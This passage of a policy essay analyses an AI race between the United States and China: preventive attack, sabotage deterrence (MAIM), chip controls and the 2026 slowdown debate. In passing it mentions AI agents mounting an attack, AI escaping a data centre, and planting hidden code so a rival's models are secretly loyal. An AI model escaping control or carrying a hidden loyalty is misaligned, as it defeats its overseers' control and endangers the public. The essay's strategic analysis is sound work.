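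Writers on AI often blur the difference between pre-emptive and preventive attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe sabotage of a superintelligence project as pre-emption because they expect states to see such a project as an imminent threat to their existence. By the usual definition, the sabotage would be preventive, since the danger comes from what the project might produce later. States would therefore still have time to try alternatives, including a bargain.

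### When no bargain can hold

A bargain may fail because of the commitment problem, which can tempt the trailing state to attack before its rival's lead becomes decisive. The same problem can tempt the leading state to attack while it is still ahead.

Suppose the two states are dividing a stake worth 1, such as influence over a region. The state falling behind would win a war now with chance p₁ and a war later with chance p₂. War would cost it c₁ and its rival c₂, both measured as shares of the stake. Fighting now is worth p₁ − c₁ to it. If it waits, its rival could get 1 − p₂ − c₂ by fighting later, so the rival will not let it keep more than p₂ + c₂. No deal can hold if fighting now is worth more than that:

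p₁ − c₁ > p₂ + c₂, which means p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂

Suppose the state's chance of winning would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 once its rival had superintelligence, and war would leave each side 0.1 worse off. The drop of 0.45 is larger than the combined loss of 0.2, so no deal can hold. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to the state, while the most it could keep by waiting is 0.15.

If nuclear retaliation raises each side's losses from war to 0.6, fighting now is worth −0.1 to the state. That is worse than giving up the whole stake, so the state waits. A larger shift in power would not change this, because the state's chance of winning cannot fall by more than 1, which is less than the two sides' combined losses of 1.2.

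That result assumes that any attack would lead to nuclear war and that the weaker state could still retaliate later. Neither is certain. If the rival's AI could disarm the weaker state, the rival would lose nothing in a later war, and waiting would be worth only 0.05. A strike on data centres also might not lead to nuclear war. If nuclear war is the only loss that matters and the attacker would lose 0.6 in one, striking is better than waiting as long as the chance of nuclear war is below 75 percent. If the attacker would lose three times the whole stake, which may be closer to the truth, the limit is 15 percent.

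The model's most serious omission is uncertainty about when, or whether, the shift will come. In the example with total costs of 0.2, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of the shift is above about 44 percent (0.2 divided by 0.45). An unsure government can also wait for better evidence and attack later, but only if it expects a warning in time. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, suggests that uncertainty could either strengthen the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

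The model also has only two countries. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. China can hope to catch up, so it has more reason to wait.

### Who is most likely to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash used three scenarios to examine how the development of AGI might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

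If Burdette and Demelash are right, the front-runner is more likely to start a war than the state that fears it. One plausible reason is that a state without AGI would have to act on a forecast, against a rival that is already ahead. A state that has AGI knows what the technology can do, and may have new weapons that make an attack easier.

A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that it names four factors in leaders' decision to attack: what kind of shift in power they expect, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if these would come quickly and last.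 If AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that convincing leaders AI will be immensely powerful may make them more careful with it, but also gives them a reason to attack each other.

At present, most leaders probably do not believe the argument strongly enough to attack a rival. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

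### Osirak and Iran

Governments have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes for similar reasons. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and had no nuclear weapons, so it could do little to retaliate. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid.

Defenders of the raid say that without it Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. But after the raid Iraq began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid made Iraq more determined to build a bomb.

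Iran's nuclear programme was harder to destroy because it was spread over several sites, one of them inside a mountain. David Abecassis notes in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have damaged. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed the main enrichment sites. American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to two years, and afterwards international inspectors could not verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. Eight months after the bombing, both countries were at war with Iran again.

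A large data centre is an easier target than a nuclear plant inside a mountain. It costs billions of dollars, gives off a lot of heat and is hard to put underground. But its most valuable product, a model's weights, is much easier to save than a reactor or a row of centrifuges. The weights fit on a drive that one person can carry, and the owner can keep copies in several countries.

An attacker would also have to hit many more targets. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Unlike Iraq and Iran, both countries could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Data centres also do much ordinary commercial work, so the victim might see a strike on its AI as a strike on its whole economy.

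### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states could turn the temptation to attack into a form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would threaten to disable any rival project that looked like a bid for sole control of superintelligence. States would expect such a project to fail, so they wouldn't try to race ahead. They believe the threat already exists in a rough form, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage.

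A state carrying out the threat would start with mild measures and move to harsher ones only if those failed. The table combines the steps in the original proposal with examples from its later critics and defenders.

| Step | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Espionage** | Watching a laboratory's progress or stealing its model | Does not stop the rival's work |
| **Covert sabotage** | Corrupting a training run, or paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables | The developer can repair the damage and resume |
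| **Open cyberattack** | Disabling data centres or their power supply | The victim may treat it as an act of war |
| **Physical attack** | Firing missiles at data centres and power plants | There are many targets, in a nuclear-armed country |
| **Wider hostilities** | Attacking things unrelated to AI | The war may be impossible to limit |

The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff in which a state retaliates after an enemy attacks. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat therefore works even if the victim never learns who sabotaged it. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but that comparison has looked less encouraging since war broke out with Iran in 2026.

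Hendrycks and Khoja say the arrangement would be more stable if governments explained in advance how they would escalate, discussed which projects they would find intolerable, and gave each other ways to check what their data centres are doing. They say governments should also avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a breakout.

That last measure conflicts with what a state needs for sole control of its AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy writes that someone who prefers MAIM to racing might build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is happening inside. A government that did this would leave its most valuable technology within reach of foreign spies, and probably of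 terrorists and criminals too.

### Seeing the danger in time

The threat works only if each state can tell how close its rivals are to winning. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the proposal understates how hard this is. Abecassis points out that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that better training methods and supporting software can extend its abilities after it is finished. A foreign government would have to make the same judgement from outside.

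Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies will watch rival laboratories anyway, and that security at most of these laboratories is remarkably lax. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections. Abecassis considers this argument circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and so cannot use that threat to obtain inspections. It would have to threaten something else, such as an attack on assets unrelated to AI, which few governments would tolerate.

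Even with good information, a state would need to know when to act. The clearest red line in the proposal is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis thinks this is nearly the last possible moment to act, since the step from automated research to a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal might be very short. He cites people who think the whole process could happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

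A front-runner could also move in small steps toward the point at which rivals would sabotage it. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. For example, AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, and no government has publicly treated that as grounds for sabotage.

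But a red line does not have to be exact to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still restrains it. These are good replies to the demand for precision, but they work less well against salami slicing, because a blackout is obvious when it happens, while the last step before an intelligence explosion may look much like the step before it.

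### How much sabotage would achieve

Most sabotage would only delay a project. Developers monitor training closely and save copies of the model as it trains, so after an attack they could resume from the last good copy. Wildeford and Delaney note that a company can rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere, and that new methods may let it spread training over many sites.

Suppose China is seven months behind and Chinese sabotage halves the speed of American progress. If Chinese progress continues at full speed, China catches up in 14 months. But the United States would probably sabotage Chinese projects in return. If both countries work at half speed, the gap between their models stays the same, and China needs 14 months instead of seven to reach the current American level. Mutual sabotage would then give safety researchers more time without changing who wins.

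Defenders of the proposal think a determined attacker could do better. Hendrycks and Khoja believe the supply chain for the best AI chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Delaney suggests an attacker could hide malicious code in a rival's models, or merely claim to have done so. A government that suspected its AI was secretly loyal to someone else would hesitate to use it for war, so even a false claim might delay a decisive advantage.

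Stealing a rival's model might achieve as much as destroying it. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader who defended the proposal argued that stealing a model's weights is a kind of attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft is also less likely to start a war. But it would help only against the danger that one state dominates the other. If the danger is loss of control, theft would add a second project whose AI might escape.

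Delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that a state loses its project whether it halts the work or has it sabotaged, so it might as well continue in case the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that continuing would have further drawbacks. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would convince others that it wanted to dominate them. These drawbacks would discourage a cautious government, but one that expected to rule the world or be ruled might gladly accept them. Abecassis concludes that deterring such a government would require threats against much more than its AI.

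### The risk of escalation

Broader threats bring back the dangers that had kept the two sides from fighting. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to nuclear retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how the danger could grow over time if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, leaving only the threat of missile attack.

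A state might also attack by mistake. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr foresee each side scrutinising the other's AI with "an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this could happen but blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. They think agreed steps and regular talks would at least make the attacks less sudden. They may be right about the source of the danger, but a government that publicly adopted MAIM would also make preventive attack seem more normal.

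The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a bleaker view in which deterrence fails completely. If the first state to deploy AGI wins everything, each state has a reason to deploy an unsafe system before its rival can. Both are then in a "suicide region", where they know the technology could destroy them but fear losing the race even more. This follows if neither can slow the other down, but sabotage, despite its faults, gives the state that is behind an alternative to losing or deploying an unsafe system.

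Delaney has put rough odds on the proposal, assuming the United States is ahead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgements, and lowering each by 10 points would cut the result to 15 percent. He grants that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

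Some RAND researchers would rather make AI projects hard to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and do not try to win or slow the race. According to Kreps and colleagues, Mueller distinguishes three ways to avert an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and giving the rival good reasons to prefer peace.

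Mazarr's view is nearly the opposite of the advice to keep data centres exposed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate. If so, there is little for a rival to prevent, and exposed data centres are an unnecessary risk. But if an intelligence explosion takes only months, hiding and hardening data centres would make the explosion harder for others to notice or stop. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough between two governments that trust each other so little.

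### Taiwan's chip plants

A rival could attack the American AI industry by attacking Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that American AI companies use. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight to defend the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

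A blockade or invasion of Taiwan could stop the supply of new chips to American companies. It would hurt China too, but export controls already limit the advanced chips China can buy, so it has less to lose. China would probably not gain working factories by seizing the island, because the plants depend on foreign machines and materials, and on skilled engineers who might leave or be unable to work.

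Stopping production at Taiwan's chip plants would not disable the chips already in American data centres, so it would slow the United States most if it happened well before an intelligence explosion, and might do very little once one had begun. A Chinese government that believed that winning the AI race would bring a decisive advantage would therefore have a reason to act over Taiwan sooner. American factories that made the same chips would weaken that reason, but they would also reduce the American stake in defending Taiwan.

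China has wanted Taiwan since long before AI became a concern, so it would be hard to tell afterwards whether AI had caused a war over the island. A war that began for other reasons could also lead to attacks on AI facilities. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on data centres in the United States would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

### What players did in strategy games

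Researchers have used games to see how people might respond to a rival's progress. Abecassis describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed down but continued. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls this a limited sample.

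Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on a series of RAND exercises called "Day After AGI". The advice participants gave the American government depended on how much time they thought it had. Those who believed that the first to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's finding that beliefs about the technology affect the risk of attack.

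In both sets of games, the players knew the subject was powerful AI and had to respond to it. Real leaders might ignore warnings until late, or hesitate because a rival could strike their cities in return. The results are therefore better evidence of which measures people would consider than of how far a government would go.

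## Slowing down alone while rivals continue

If a front-runner slows down alone because it thinks its AI is becoming dangerous, a rival that keeps working may build the decisive tool first. If that rival would use the tool against everyone else, the front-runner has given up its own security without making anyone else's AI safer. In American debate this is the "what about China" objection. Leavy (2026) raises it in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI wins.

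The objection to slowing down alone is hard to answer for a country that is level with its rival or behind, but a country that is ahead can slow down for a while and still finish first. Dario Amodei, who has a commercial stake as head of Anthropic, accepts the objection in this limited form. According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects.

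### Spending a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion, whereas a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, too, a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without losing the race.

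If its rival keeps its pace, a front-runner with a six-month (26-week) lead that halts all development for six weeks loses 23 percent of that lead. Slowing down uses up the lead more gradually than halting. If the two sides normally advance at the same rate, the front-runner could work at half speed for a year before its rival drew level, or at 90 percent of full speed for five years.

A government that only wants to avoid defeat can give up nearly all of its lead to work on safety, but one that wants a decisive strategic advantage has to keep most of it. Even a seven-month lead may be too short to gain that advantage. The governments most eager to dominate therefore have the least time for safety work.

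A government also has to know how long its lead is. Epoch AI's estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models ranged from four to fourteen months, so using six months for safety work might put the United States behind. A rival could also suddenly eliminate the remaining lead by stealing the models, and with it the time set aside for safety work.

A developer that is ahead of its rivals may do better to use its lead to slow down late rather than early, because researchers learn more from models that resemble the dangerous ones. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, and compares research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models far more instructive. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce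 the risk.

But he also writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, slowing down until that lead was gone would usually gain less than the year or two he wants. The rest would have to come from lengthening the lead or persuading China to slow down as well, and he recommends trying both.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that even two years of slowdown would be too little, because making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without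 losing.

### Why a six-week delay may cost only a few days

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

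Lifland and his colleagues modelled the effect and found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. The figure is far less than six weeks because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff, and the AI models that help them, can keep looking for better methods and improving existing models. Pretraining will benefit from whatever they have found when it begins in January, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

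A delay at one company also doesn't necessarily set its country back by the same amount. If the second-best American company were two weeks behind Anthropic, a complete six-week halt at Anthropic would shorten the American lead over China by only two weeks, because the other company would take over first place.

A three-day delay would hardly affect the race with China, but it would also give safety researchers little extra time before dangerous models arrive. Anthropic might still use the six weeks well. It said it wanted them mainly to improve its models' alignment and the security around their weights, and better security makes a lead harder to steal. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may slow it down more than the delay does.

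### What safety rules would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of milder measures, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and report the results. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already do similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He supposed that a large company might need $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the true cost closer to 1 percent of the training cost. He allowed another 1 percent for the rules that campaigners wanted next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.

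Alexander put the American advantage in computing power at ten to one. If safety rules made training 2 percent more expensive, the advantage would fall to about 9.8 to one. He equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each further tenfold increase adds the same amount of time, the rules would shorten the American lead by three to six days.

Lifland's group estimated the effect of a waiting period, during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to improve the next one. The table compares this effect with those of the other delays. The last column assumes a six-month lead, a rival that continues at the same pace, and measures that bind every American company but nobody else.

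| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Halting all development for six weeks** | 6 weeks | 23% |
| **Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks** | 2–3 days | 1–2% |
| **Rules that add 2% to training costs** | 3–6 days | 2–3% |
| **14-day waiting period for every new model** | 2 weeks until AI does all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work | 8–15% |
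| **60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model** | 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two points | 33–83% |

Opponents of regulation are therefore wrong about existing rules, but they could be right about stronger ones. A long waiting period that applied only to American companies could use up most of a six-month lead. Alexander's figure is also less certain than the arithmetic makes it look, since much of the cost he was told about came from delay. A rich company can easily pay for more testers, but it would still lose the time spent waiting for their results.

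Alexander suspects that some safety rules would help the United States. Security that stops an AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also makes it harder for Chinese spies to get in. Tags that let governments locate chips could expose smugglers. He thinks modest rules might also prevent a small disaster that could lead a frightened public to demand much harsher rules.

Alexander is more worried about rules for the people who use AI. He says China accepts that its models will trail by a year or two and hopes to win by putting them into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A law such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires institutions that use AI in their decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, could discourage thousands of small users and help that strategy. The distinction is reasonable if superintelligence is far off. If it is near, a year's lead in models could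 matter more than faster adoption, and Alexander thinks most Chinese leaders have not taken that possibility seriously.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, traces the September debate to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on the 8th. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack by OpenAI's agents showed what a more capable swarm might do. He proposed pacing, which he distinguished from halting, in three steps:

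1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

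Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that by that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the call to slow down. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated support. All of them compete with Anthropic or invest in its competitors, and a slowdown that bound everyone would spare each company the disadvantage of slowing alone. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had dismissed the risks as overblown.

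*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump called the idea "a hoax" and said the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". It also reports that his former AI czar, David Sacks, suspected Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules to protect its early lead from newer rivals. Sacks told companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down without asking permission. He added that this was in their own interest, because they could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

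Sacks's advice doesn't address the companies' complaint that a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others. Even a company that sincerely wants to slow down might therefore ask for a rule. But he had a point about measures that require little sacrifice, since no company needs permission to invite evaluators in or to guard its weights better.

Trump's government had already used export control law to stop an American company. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about three weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The ban halted sales but not research, so it did little to reduce the lead over China. Still, the administration accepted some delay for the sake of security, even while it described AI as a race it had to win.

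The Chinese commerce ministry also criticized Amodei's essay, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. The state-run Global Times quoted three researchers who objected that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models, so it would gain commercially if Chinese developers had fewer chips. European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

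On 29 September Trump and six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". It covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the deal, as Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the companies would press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

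Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The speed limit is the waiting period in the table, which he would initially set at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe AI could be built safely.

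Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Investors evidently did not think the company had given up its position, though share prices move for many reasons.

### The proposed American ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed going much further in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason describes the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

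The objection about China applies fully to this bill, because a permanent American ban would eventually use up any lead unless other countries adopted bans too. Supporters could respond with Lifland's argument that an American pause would be the most convincing way to open negotiations. They could also reply that a country gives up nothing of value by not building a weapon that nobody can control.

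That second reply only partly succeeds, because an uncontrollable Chinese AI would endanger Americans too. As in Katja Grace's analogy of runners on thin ice, one runner staying put makes everyone safer, but most of the danger remains if the reckless runner keeps going.

In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, would be a priority in the next Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) notes. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

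### Whether chip controls buy time or provoke a race

A front-runner with a longer lead can slow down more before rivals catch up, so people who want to use the lead for safety often want to lengthen it first. Anthropic, again an interested party, argues that tighter controls on chips and on distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek made such controls even more important. In his November essay, he backs three bills on chips. He also answers the objection about China, partly by saying there are other ways to restrain it, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

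Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington also sold China the advanced chips then under discussion, the United States would add only about twice as much. His rule is that a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, so these sales would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months, about eighty times as much as the safety rules would. He finds it odd that Sacks opposed those rules for the sake of the race while working to loosen the chip controls. The administration has since allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

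Critics fear that export controls make the race worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policymakers first worried about the misuse of AI in general, then focused on China, which led to sweeping export controls in October 2022. Those controls helped turn China's chip industry into a national priority. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites an FP Analytics report suggesting that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American projects if they thought American companies were close to AGI.

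Alexander is unconvinced by the usual arguments for selling chips to China. He thinks China will build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, because it has wanted to be self-sufficient for decades. Some people say that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. He reports that they lose interest in this idea when he asks whether the United States should then restrict its own companies with much stricter safety rules. Others want to keep the American lead small so as not to alarm China. He replies that they can't also oppose safety rules on the grounds that the rules might shrink that lead.

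Part of the disagreement depends on timing. According to Alexander, China expects to take about ten years to catch up in chips. If AI becomes dangerous within three years, the controls will hold China back when it matters, and the factories it builds in response will come too late. If it takes fifteen years, the controls may have helped create a rival that no longer needs American chips. In either case, China could attack Taiwan at any time.

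Chip controls also make nobody safer unless someone uses the extra time for safety work. A country that widened its lead but kept developing AI at full speed would alarm its rival without getting any more safety work done. Amodei proposes both chip controls and a slowdown, but the government that controls the chips has so far rejected the slowdown.

### Whether followers would slow down too

All the arithmetic so far assumes that China keeps its pace when American companies slow down, which may be too pessimistic. Chinese laboratories learn from American models, by distillation and in other ways, and they would have less to learn from if new models came out less often. *America First* suggests that a slowdown among American companies alone might therefore preserve most of their lead. It describes this as speculation and proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on what was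 already public from American models.

If half of a follower's progress came from copying American work, and the copying stopped at the same moment as American development, a six-week halt would shrink the American lead by three weeks instead of six. But a follower six months behind would still have six months of published work to copy, so at first it might not slow down at all. The effect would be larger if the slowdown lasted long enough for the follower to run out of work to copy.

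Alexander gives reasons for and against expecting an American pause to slow China. He thinks most technical advances spread quickly between the two countries, or one side steals them, which suggests that followers depend on the leader. But he also thinks the quality of a model depends mainly on the computing power behind it. If so, a pause would do little to slow China, because it would not change how many chips China has.

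American companies could also slow copying by publishing less while continuing to develop AI at full speed. *America First* notes that public and internal progress need not slow down together. This would protect the lead with very little sacrifice, but it would defeat most of the purpose of a slowdown, because the most dangerous models might be the ones that companies keep to themselves. China would also find it harder to see whether American development had slowed.

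### Fearing both AI and China

Amodei fears that AI may escape human control, and he also fears what China would do with AI that it controls. Bauschard thinks these fears contradict each other, because Amodei describes AI systems that might threaten humanity but treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he writes about China.

If nobody knows yet whether people will be able to control advanced AI, a country can reasonably fear both that it will lose control of its own AI and that a rival will control its AI well enough to attack with it. Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead allows for both cases. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks which abilities a Chinese lead would consist of, how large it would have to be, and how long it would last, since a country could lead on a benchmark for a month without being able to defeat any rival.

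Staying at the front, the policy that follows from the two fears, is harder to defend than the fears themselves. Amodei argues that a careful company at the front can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic runs its race to the top by racing to superintelligence, which leads others to join both races. Amodei acknowledges that a company can also set an example from second place, though with less force, which weakens the case for being first.

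Anthropic's interests also make its position hard to judge from outside. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was winning and preparing to go public. Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, thinks the proposal was designed to fail. Nvidia has an equally obvious interest in opposing a slowdown, because it profits from faster development and from sales to China.

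Amodei's argument could be right even if his motives were selfish, and parts of his plan, such as embedded evaluators, would still be useful. His position depends much more on his belief that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small" in about the time that a lead can provide. If Lifland is right that this would take many years, no American lead is long enough, and chip controls are unlikely to extend it enough. The United States would then have to reach an agreement with China or accept a risk that it could not make small.

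## Slowing down by agreement

If the United States and China slowed down together, the United States could spend more time on safety without using up its lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should prefer such an agreement. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and want above all to survive. They then ask what a race would be like under these assumptions.

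### How the case for racing turns against itself

The first danger is war. If a front-runner's project would soon leave its rivals defenceless, they have a reason to attack before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of this:

- The rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing to build it, and the front-runner has no reason to hurry.
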